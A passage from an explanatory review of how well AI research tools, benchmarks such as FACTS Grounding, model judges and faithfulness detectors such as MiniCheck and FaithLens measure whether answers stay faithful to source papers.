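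The feature can cite only text, so it cannot point to a result that appears only in a figure or cite a scanned PDF with no extractable text. Anthropic warns developers who extract several values from a document, such as enrollment and dropouts, to check that each value has a citation, because the feature does not guarantee one.

Google's NotebookLM lets people upload sources and ask questions about them. Google states in *Use chat in NotebookLM* that chat answers use only data from those sources, but it doesn't explain how the product ensures this. Readers can hover over a citation to see the quotation, or select it to go to that place in the source. Going to the source would help with a quotation like "the effect lasts after treatment ends", because readers would see the words before it. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, when a source is very short, NotebookLM cites the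 whole document instead of quoting a passage.

Elicit, a research assistant for academic papers, puts numbers after the claims in a long answer, and each number opens the quotations most relevant to that claim. The company introduced this because a single quotation usually supports only a small part of a long answer. Buchmann and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-3.5's answers to QASPER questions.

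### Independent tests

In the most relevant outside test of these products, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, mainly news articles and legal documents. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, ranging from broad to very specific, about sets of 10, 100 or 300 documents, though ChatGPT could not take the largest set.

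Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses (13%) contained unsupported content, compared with 10 of the 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini (40%). Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM's citations helped, but the products also differ in their models and in how they process documents. One person graded all the responses, and with so few of them the gap could be due to chance.

The products seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they described a document's purpose or audience with no basis in the text, or stated one person's opinion as fact. A senator's view of TikTok, for example, became a plain statement about its dangers. NotebookLM made these errors too. A quotation can help readers notice such errors only if they compare it with the wording of the claim, because the same quotation could accompany both "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The paper concludes that the drug lowers blood pressure".

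Outside researchers can also have trouble measuring faithfulness when a product hides part of its process. *MedDiscover*, a paper on a question-answering system for research on the body's small molecules, asked NotebookLM 30 questions about 10 publications. It could not fully apply its measure of faithfulness because NotebookLM doesn't show which passages it retrieved. The answers could have been checked against the full publications, but that takes more work and measures something slightly different.

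Several teams have tested how well Elicit extracts data from papers for systematic reviews, which gather and compare all the studies on a question. The results vary widely:

- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, report precision, recall and F1 between 88.8% and 92.2% for Elicit and ChatGPT. They found seven made-up items, or 4% of the extracted data.
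- In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method*, 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 responses about glaucoma studies were accurate and 12.5% were wrong. Most of the others were missing. ChatPDF, a similar product, was accurate on 60.3% and wrong on 14.7%.
- In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, which covers 20 randomized trials, 4.3% of Elicit's extractions deviated from those of human reviewers, but another 45.7% matched only partly.

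Much of the variation may come from how each team treated missing or incomplete answers. Errors were less common than omissions in the glaucoma study, but a reader comparing forty trials needs to know about both. These figures cover only the extracted values, not whether the quotations beside them supported those values.

In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues ran the same requests on the same papers from different user accounts and compared the extracted values and supporting quotations. The values agreed 90% of the time, but the quotations agreed only 46% of the time. When they repeated the work after Elicit had switched to its "high-accuracy" mode, 77% of the values and 10% of the quotations matched those from the earlier version.

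Those percentages measure consistency, not accuracy, since two different quotations can both be good evidence. Elicit has also changed since these tests, and its *Help Center* now directs users of its former data-extraction and paper-chat tools to a newer research agent. Still, anyone using such a product for a review should save the quotation along with the value, because a second run may well return a different quotation.

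## FACTS Grounding: model judges that pass or fail a whole answer

FACTS Grounding is Google DeepMind's benchmark for answers based on a supplied document. Model judges decide whether the document supports an answer, whereas *ResearchQA* searches the paper for quotations. The whole answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim.

People wrote all 1,719 of the benchmark's requests, and each comes with a document from the web and an instruction to use only that document. According to the benchmark's announcement, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), 29% of the requests concern medicine, 22% concern law, and the rest concern technology, finance and retail. In most of them, the model has to find facts or find and summarize them. One request is for a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancy outcomes in women over 40.

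Few of the documents in FACTS Grounding are as demanding as a research paper. They average 2,500 tokens, compared with nearly 12,000 for the papers in PeerQA. The longest have 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A high score therefore shows that a model can keep to a fairly short, plain text, but is weaker evidence that it can keep to a long paper full of technical tables.

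Google released 860 of the requests and kept 859 private so that developers could not train on them. The documents were already on the web, so models may have learned their contents. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, and that staying within a document is a different skill from remembering it. But an answer recalled from training still passes if the document supports it.

### Disqualifying evasive answers

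A vague answer can avoid unsupported claims just as a refusal can. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges affecting its revenue. The document supports this answer, but the answer is useless because it gives no specific reasons.

Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first decide whether an answer addresses the request. If all three reject it, the answer counts as a failure. This step lowered models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

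The filter probably misses most inadequate answers. In a test on 450 answers with human labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 37% of the inadequate ones and GPT-4o about 19%. The filter rejects an answer only if all three judges agree, so it could have caught at most about 19%. These figures assume that the published error rates treat "inadequate" as the positive label. If "adequate" were the positive label, each judge would have rejected most of the adequate answers, which is unlikely given how little the scores dropped.

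The same three models then judge whether the document supports the answer. The prompt for GPT-4o and Gemini has them label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of support, and copy out the relevant excerpt for each supported or contradicted sentence. Each judge's score for a model is the share of the model's answers that the judge passes, and the final score is the average of the three. An answer that only one judge passes therefore earns a third of a point.

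### What one unsupported claim costs

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are unsupported, and each claim has the same chance of being wrong regardless of the others. An answer with 20 claims passes only if all 20 have support:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of the answers fail, even though 98% of the claims are supported. The pass rate would be 90% with five claims per answer and 36% with fifty.

Real mistakes probably cluster in the same answers, because a model that misreads a table may get several claims wrong at once. A hundred answers with 20 claims each contain 2,000 claims. If 40 of those claims are unsupported and all 40 fall in ten answers, 90% of the answers pass. Converting a pass rate into a share of unsupported claims therefore requires knowing how the mistakes are distributed across answers.

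Longer answers may also contain a larger share of unsupported claims. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a study of training models to write long answers, one version of a small Qwen model made about 20 claims per answer and had a grounding accuracy of 0.32, while another made about 46 and scored 0.08. The two versions had different training rewards, so length may not be the cause.

Failing a whole answer for one unsupported claim suits readers who will rely on all of it, since one invented side effect in a summary of a drug trial can do harm however good the rest is. The rule is less informative for comparing models, because an answer with one error gets the same mark as an answer with ten, and a developer can raise a model's score by making its answers shorter. Detectors that check each claim separately show how many claims are unsupported.

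### How often the judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge on about 400 answers that people had labeled as grounded or not. For each judge, they chose the prompt with the highest macro-F1, the measure PeerQA uses for answerability. Plain accuracy would have been misleading here too, because with one prompt GPT-4o agreed with the human label 84% of the time but passed 98% of the ungrounded answers.

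Even with the chosen prompts, the judges made many mistakes. The last two columns of the table show the average score each judge would give to a model whose answers were 87% grounded and to one whose answers were 50% grounded.

| | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed | Score if 87% are grounded | Score if 50% are grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 90% | 76% |
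| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 76% | 58% |
| Average of the three | 45% | 11% | 83% | 67% |

GPT-4o passes 76% of the answers, including some that are ungrounded. Out of 100 answers, 87 are grounded, and GPT-4o passes 83% of them, or about 72. It also passes 32% of the 13 ungrounded answers, or about 4.

The two imagined models differ by 37 points in their true share of grounded answers, but their average scores differ by only 16. At these error rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 89%, and one with no grounded answers would still score about 45%, so the benchmark's effective range is about 44 points rather than 100.

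Models tend to favor their own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the effect of this preference, but it can't remove errors that the judges share, and all three pass far too many ungrounded answers.

### Correcting a score

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share of grounded answers. Let *t* be that share, *g* the share of grounded answers that the judge passes and *b* the share of ungrounded answers that it passes. Then:

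score = *g* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*)

*t* = (score − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

For GPT-4o in the example, *t* = (0.764 − 0.32) / (0.83 − 0.32) ≈ 0.87, the share we started with. The formula dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying this correction to model judges. It also shows that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models, because the judge passes many of their bad answers, and too low for strong ones, because it fails some of their good answers. With GPT-4o's error rates, scores switch from too high to too low when about 65% of a model's answers are grounded.

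The correction makes a score less precise because the error rates are estimates. GPT-4o's 32% error rate, for instance, comes from only 62 ungrounded answers. If GPT-4o alone graded all 1,719 answers, its raw score of 76% would have a margin of about two points either way. The corrected score of 87% would have a margin of about eight points by Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula. The margins on the FACTS leaderboard are around two points, and they account for chance in the choice of requests but not for the judges' mistakes.

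When the same error rates apply to every model, the correction changes the distances between models but not their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a judge is worse at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. On biology questions, Mistral Large, as judge, was 38 percentage points more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one from a Qwen model, but only 9 points more likely for a Gemma model. In one biology comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model, though this brings back much of the human labor that the judge was meant to save.

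### New judges in version 2

In December 2025, Google replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using a revised prompt but the same requests (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). The team chose this combination by testing judges on 320 newly labeled answers, 252 of which were grounded. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall published in the paper.

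| | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 85% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 51% | 17% |

The original judges did far worse on these answers than on the earlier set. GPT-4o passed 71% of the ungrounded answers, compared with 32% before. The new answers may contain subtler mistakes, or the old prompt in this test may differ from the one GPT-4o originally used. Either way, correcting a score with error rates measured on different answers would be unsafe.

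Changing only the prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5 passed 283 of the 320 answers (88%) with the old prompt and 205 (64%) with the new one. With the new prompt, it caught many more ungrounded answers but also failed about four times as many grounded ones.

The table shows some of the version 2 scores beside the same models' scores on FACTS Parametric, a companion test in which models must answer questions about obscure facts from memory.

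| | Grounding, version 2 | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Better recall of facts doesn't seem to make a model better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scores much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but five points lower on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same memory score but differ by eight points on grounding.

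Some of the gaps in scores may come from the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both grade the test and rank second and third on it. No Claude or Grok model is a judge, so those two families are at a disadvantage if judges also favor other models from their own company.

### Comparing scores across versions

Scores from versions 1 and 2 can't be compared directly. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3, apparently under version 1, but the same model scores 69.9 under version 2 on the same requests. The best score when version 1 launched was 83.6, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't show that it kept to documents better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has 74.2 on version 2.

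Version 2 may also have less room for improvement than it seems. At the error rates in the judge table, a model with perfectly grounded answers would score only about 78 on the grounding test. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led that test with 76.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes considerable headroom because no model averaged 70%, but that average covers all four of its tests.

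That ceiling is only a rough estimate, because at the same error rates a model with no grounded answers would score about 42, and o4-mini scored 29.3. Disqualifications and the small number of labeled answers could each explain part of the difference. Any remaining difference would mean that the judges are stricter with o4-mini's answers than with those in the test set, which is the situation Fiedler warns about.

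*Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of large models, ran FACTS Grounding outside the leaderboard, using the 860 public requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Scores from that setup are not comparable with those from either official version. Anyone quoting a FACTS Grounding score should name the version and the judges.

### When a judge overrules its reference

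A judge of faithfulness, like the model it grades, has to rely on the paper and not on facts learned in training. If a judge has learned that the drug in the blood-pressure trial doesn't work, it might fail an answer that correctly reports the paper's conclusion. It might also pass the remark that chemists first developed the drug for migraine, because the remark is true, even though it isn't in the paper. A judge and an answering model trained on much the same text could easily have learned the same facts.

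In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they have learned. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They gave 13 judges one answer that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. The judges had to grade by the reference they were given, so if it said "Joyce John II", that answer should pass.

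Accuracy dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the original references, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of the answers correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49.8% with randomly chosen false references, about what it would get by rejecting every answer, and to 77.1% with more plausible ones. The judges were especially likely to misgrade answers that matched the false reference, often marking them wrong.

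GPT-5 was much more reliable and lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2% on SciQ, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Larger models were not consistently better.

The judges could do the task well enough, since the drop nearly disappeared when the replacement reference matched what a judge had learned in training. The drop was larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, and larger when the false reference named a famous person. Similarly, Jeripity Venkata found that models answering questions accepted a false statement less often when its subject was well known.

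Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. When the references were random, a more direct instruction reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, though this helped when the false references were plausible.

These results are relevant to both versions of FACTS Grounding. GPT-4o was one of the version 1 judges, so its knowledge may have affected some of those scores. GPT-5, a version 2 judge, did well in these tests, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test the other version 2 judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

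They also used short reference answers instead of documents. Having to copy out a supporting excerpt may make it harder for a FACTS judge to rely on memory, and few ordinary documents contain a claim as odd as Joyce John II being a goalkeeper. But research papers contain claims that contradict what a judge has learned, and the SciQ results suggest that judges are most likely to overrule a source on settled scientific facts. A direct test would change a well-known result throughout a paper, then have the judge grade one answer that repeats the changed result and another that gives the original.

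## FaithLens and related detectors: checking an answer claim by claim

A detector is a model built only to decide whether a text supports a claim. FACTS Grounding passes or fails a whole answer, but a detector can check each claim separately and show a reader which ones to distrust. FaithLens, released in December 2025, is a small detector that also explains its verdicts.

### Four steps and a score

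The usual procedure has four steps. A program splits the answer into single claims, finds the passages most relevant to each one, decides whether a passage entails the claim, and combines the verdicts. The most common score is:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a model gives this answer about the blood-pressure trial: "The trial enrolled 240 patients and lasted twelve weeks. The average upper reading fell from 152 to 140, and 36 patients dropped out. Chemists first developed the drug for migraine."

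| Claim | True? | Supported by the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 patients. | Yes | Yes |
| The trial lasted twelve weeks. | Yes | Yes |
| The average upper reading fell from 152 to 140. | Yes | Yes |
| Thirty-six patients dropped out. | Yes | Yes |
| Chemists first developed the drug for migraine. | Yes | No |

The answer scores 4/5 = 0.80, although everything in it is true. The score also depends on how the program splits the answer. If it checks whole sentences, two of three pass and the score is 0.67. If it treats the readings of 152 and 140 as separate claims, five of six pass and the score is 0.83. Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split both answers.

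### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore, which Baumgärtner and colleagues used on PeerQA, dates from 2023 and has 355 million parameters. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore cuts the document into pieces of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, then scores every sentence against every piece. It keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages them. Its 4.7 million training examples came from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and recognizing paraphrases.

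*MiniCheck* (2024) found that such detectors often overlooked part of a claim, or failed when the support was spread over several sentences. It used GPT-4 to write training documents in which each fact depended on two sentences. For the blood-pressure trial, one sentence might give the enrollment of 240 and another the 36 dropouts. Together they support the claim that 15% of the patients dropped out. GPT-4 then wrote a version of the document that left out one of the two sentences and so no longer supported the claim. A model trained on both versions has to learn to look for both facts.

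The researchers tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets of claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A detector that accepts everything scores 50%. The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the whole test set cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

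### Where the steps fail

Splitting an answer into claims can remove a qualifier. Suppose an answer correctly reports that the researchers suspect, but did not test, that the drug works better in older patients. If the program reduces this to "The drug works better in older patients", the paper doesn't support the claim, and the answer gets a lower score even though it was faithful.

Splitting can also hide an error. "Thirty-six patients dropped out because of side effects" might become "Thirty-six patients dropped out" and "Some patients had side effects". The paper could support both without giving any reason for the dropouts.

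Splitting sentences into smaller claims doesn't make detectors much more accurate. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, it raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. The main benefit is that a reader can see which part of a sentence has no support.

Searching for passages fails when the evidence is scattered. If the methods section gives the 240 patients and the results section gives the 36 dropouts, the two numbers may never appear together in a piece that AlignScore checks, so it could reject the correct dropout rate of 15%. Splitting a table can also separate a number from its column heading. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) points out that cutting a document into continuous pieces can break up its sections and paragraphs, which makes a correct claim harder to verify.

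Keeping only the highest score causes the opposite error. Suppose the paper's introduction describes an earlier trial with 400 patients. The false claim "The trial enrolled 400 patients" would pass because it closely matches that one passage.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran six detectors on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and the sentences around them. Including more of the surrounding sentences made most detectors' scores more stable, though the effect varied by field. The detectors were less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source. A paper's main conclusion is likely to be one of these claims, since the abstract, results and discussion all discuss it.

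A detector's verdict can depend on how a summary is worded. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as using synonyms or simpler sentences. All six detectors' scores changed. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but it had trouble with negations that left the meaning the same, such as "Not every patient finished the trial" for "Some patients dropped out".

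### How FaithLens learned to explain its verdicts

AlignScore and MiniCheck return a score without a reason. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to write out its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then a verdict. They define a faithful claim much as Rashkin and colleagues do.

The training data was public and included examples made with MiniCheck's method. It had correct verdicts but no explanations, so the researchers had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict for each example. They then removed examples in three ways:

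- They dropped an example if DeepSeek's verdict disagreed with the original label.
- They dropped it if the explanation did not make the Llama model more confident in the right verdict.
- They built a small set of varied test cases and dropped the example if showing it to the Llama model helped with fewer than half of them.

The three filters cut the data from about 52,000 examples to 28,000. The last one was meant to preserve variety, because the other two tend to favor easy examples.

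After training on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. An output earned one point each for the right verdict, the correct format and a useful explanation. An explanation counted as useful if an untrained Llama model reached the right verdict when given the document, claim and explanation.

That test doesn't establish that an explanation is accurate, because one that only stated the right verdict confidently might persuade the untrained model and earn the point. Si and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only where the verdict was correct. FaithLens averaged 90.4 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 94.4. The ratings don't show how misleading an explanation is when the verdict is wrong, which is when a reader most needs to notice the error.

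### FaithLens against larger models

The researchers tested FaithLens on twelve sets of claims. Eleven came from a later version of LLM-AggreFact, and the twelfth, HoVer, requires combining several facts. They used cleaned versions because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabeled. The table shows macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. ExpertQA, one of the twelve sets, contains answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

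| | Average of twelve sets | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 80.3 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 75.0 |

FaithLens has the highest average, but its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and newer large models may well do better. Its clearest advantage is cost. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Three of the larger models beat it on ExpertQA, which is probably the test set most like questions about research.

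The Llama model scored 56.3 before training, so the method made a large difference. The average fell to 81.2 without the data filters and to 82.6 without reinforcement learning. Splitting claims into smaller ones raised FaithLens's score by only 0.2 points, in line with MiniCheck's results.

FaithLens processes only text, so it can't check a claim against a figure. Its verdict is either faithful or unfaithful, so a reader has to rely on the explanation to learn whether an unfaithful claim contradicts the paper or adds something that isn't in it.

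### Reasoning and false alarms

DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 on these sets with reasoning and 76.8 without it, which suggests that detectors should reason before they decide. But in *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that while reasoning usually made detectors more accurate overall, it often made them catch fewer errors when the false-alarm rate had to be very low.

A false alarm is a faithful answer that the detector flags as unfaithful. Most detectors estimate the probability that an answer is unfaithful, and a user can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging an answer. The researchers tested this on six sets of questions, each with a source text and an answer. Lynx-8B is a model trained to detect unfaithful answers, and QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model.

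| | Accuracy | Errors caught with 1% false alarms | Errors caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B, direct verdict | 71.9% | 46.5% | 59.0% |
| Lynx-8B, with reasoning | 83.0% | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| QwQ-32B, direct verdict | 81.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 85.8% | 39.2% | 69.1% |

The likely cause is overconfidence. After reasoning, a model tends to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even when it is wrong, so a higher threshold can't remove its mistaken flags without also removing many correct ones.

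Limiting false alarms matters because most answers are usually faithful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful. With reasoning and its normal threshold, QwQ-32B would catch about 41 of the 50 but also flag about 98 faithful answers, so most of its flags would be wrong. With false alarms limited to 1%, it would wrongly flag about 10 answers and catch 20 unfaithful ones with reasoning or 26 without.

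The effect of reasoning varies with the material. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, reasoning cut the share of errors that QwQ-32B caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 54.0% to 23.6%, but on CovidQA it raised the share from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the probabilities obtained with and without reasoning raised the CovidQA share further, to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues recommend this averaging as a simple remedy, though it requires running the detector twice.

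FaithLens also reasons before giving its verdict. Its macro-F1 scores describe only one threshold, so they can't show whether it has the same weakness.

### How strict are the human labels?

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but careful people disagree about what a text supports. When three of the researchers behind *MiniCheck* independently labeled 80 training examples and then settled their differences, their individual labels matched the final ones 85% to 88% of the time. Some disagreements were about reasonable inferences, such as the claim that a couple had married in a Scottish village, based on a document that described them living there after their wedding.

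Annotators may also be more lenient than their instructions require. Many datasets give each summary a single label, which should be "faithful" only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators follow that rule. Five open models judged each sentence of the summaries in four datasets. The paper then compared each human label with the summary's lowest sentence verdict, which follows the rule, and with the average of its sentence verdicts.

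The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models in two of the datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. Annotators therefore seem to accept some summaries that are only mostly faithful. They might well accept the five-claim answer about the blood-pressure trial, where the average is 0.80 but the lowest verdict is zero.

Mistakes by the models could also produce this pattern, since one wrong verdict changes the lowest score more than the average. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences and found the models accurate enough for the comparison to hold. They also looked at summaries that annotators had called faithful but in which each of the five models flagged at least one unsupported sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the dataset. In a sample of these summaries, a reviewer examined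 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

In one dataset, many of those errors were menus and other web-page text left in the summaries, so they are weak evidence of how annotators read. But annotators also sometimes approved individual sentences that contained an unsupported detail.

Two of the four datasets come from LLM-AggreFact, the collection used to test MiniCheck and FaithLens. If an annotator missed an error, a detector that catches it loses points. The cleaned labels that Si and colleagues used may reduce this problem, but a detector could still gain a few points by missing the same errors as the annotators.

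### Findings stated too broadly

A summary of a paper can get every number right and still claim more than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They used 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

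- A result about particular people or quantities becomes a statement about a whole category.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one. "Did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, in a study of coffee, became "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes a recommendation. A study's support for the Mediterranean diet became advice that it "should be considered".

In one of the more serious examples, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison.

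Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 contained none of these broader statements. The table shows how many of those 80 gained one in the summary. One prompt asked only for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
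| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Three of the four models tested with both prompts did worse when asked for accuracy, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

Experts had also summarized the full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The models in this comparison were versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be different now.

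The measure also counts some harmless changes as overgeneralizations. The researchers define statements about whole categories as being in the present tense, so tense strongly affects the result. For the four older models with a detailed breakdown, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. "The study concluded that surgery is associated with less cancer" counts as broader than a text with "was associated", though many readers would see no difference. Medical journals often prefer the past tense, so house style may partly explain the experts' better results.

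Still, the dulaglutide example shows a real problem that detectors could easily miss. Most of the broad claim matches the paper, but it omits the limits on the result. MiniCheck's training removes whole facts from a document, which gives a model little practice at noticing that a claim lacks a qualifier. The experts who graded PaperQA2's articles also found statements that went further than their sources. To catch claims like these, a checker has to confirm that the result appears in the paper and also compare who was studied, for how long and against what.

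### Tests on full papers

There is little evidence of how well these detectors work on full research papers. Average document length in the original LLM-AggreFact datasets ranges from about 100 to 1,900 words, far shorter than a typical research paper. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its tests don't require combining evidence from widely separated places. FaithLens's high scores come largely from LLM-AggreFact as well.

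Mujahid and colleagues did at least test AlignScore and MiniCheck on longer scientific material. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for most papers without splitting them. But their experiments measured whether scores stayed the same after harmless rewording, not whether the verdicts were right, so even a detector that accepted every claim would have looked perfectly stable.

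Testing accuracy requires people to read long papers and label individual claims, which is slow and expensive. Mujahid and colleagues name only two datasets of long documents with such labels, LongSciVerify and LongEval. Buchmann and colleagues compared their trained checker with human labels on QASPER, but they gave it only the paragraphs a model had cited. Someone who wants to use FaithLens on full papers should first try it on a few dozen claims they have checked by hand, including some that depend on tables and some that drop a qualifier.
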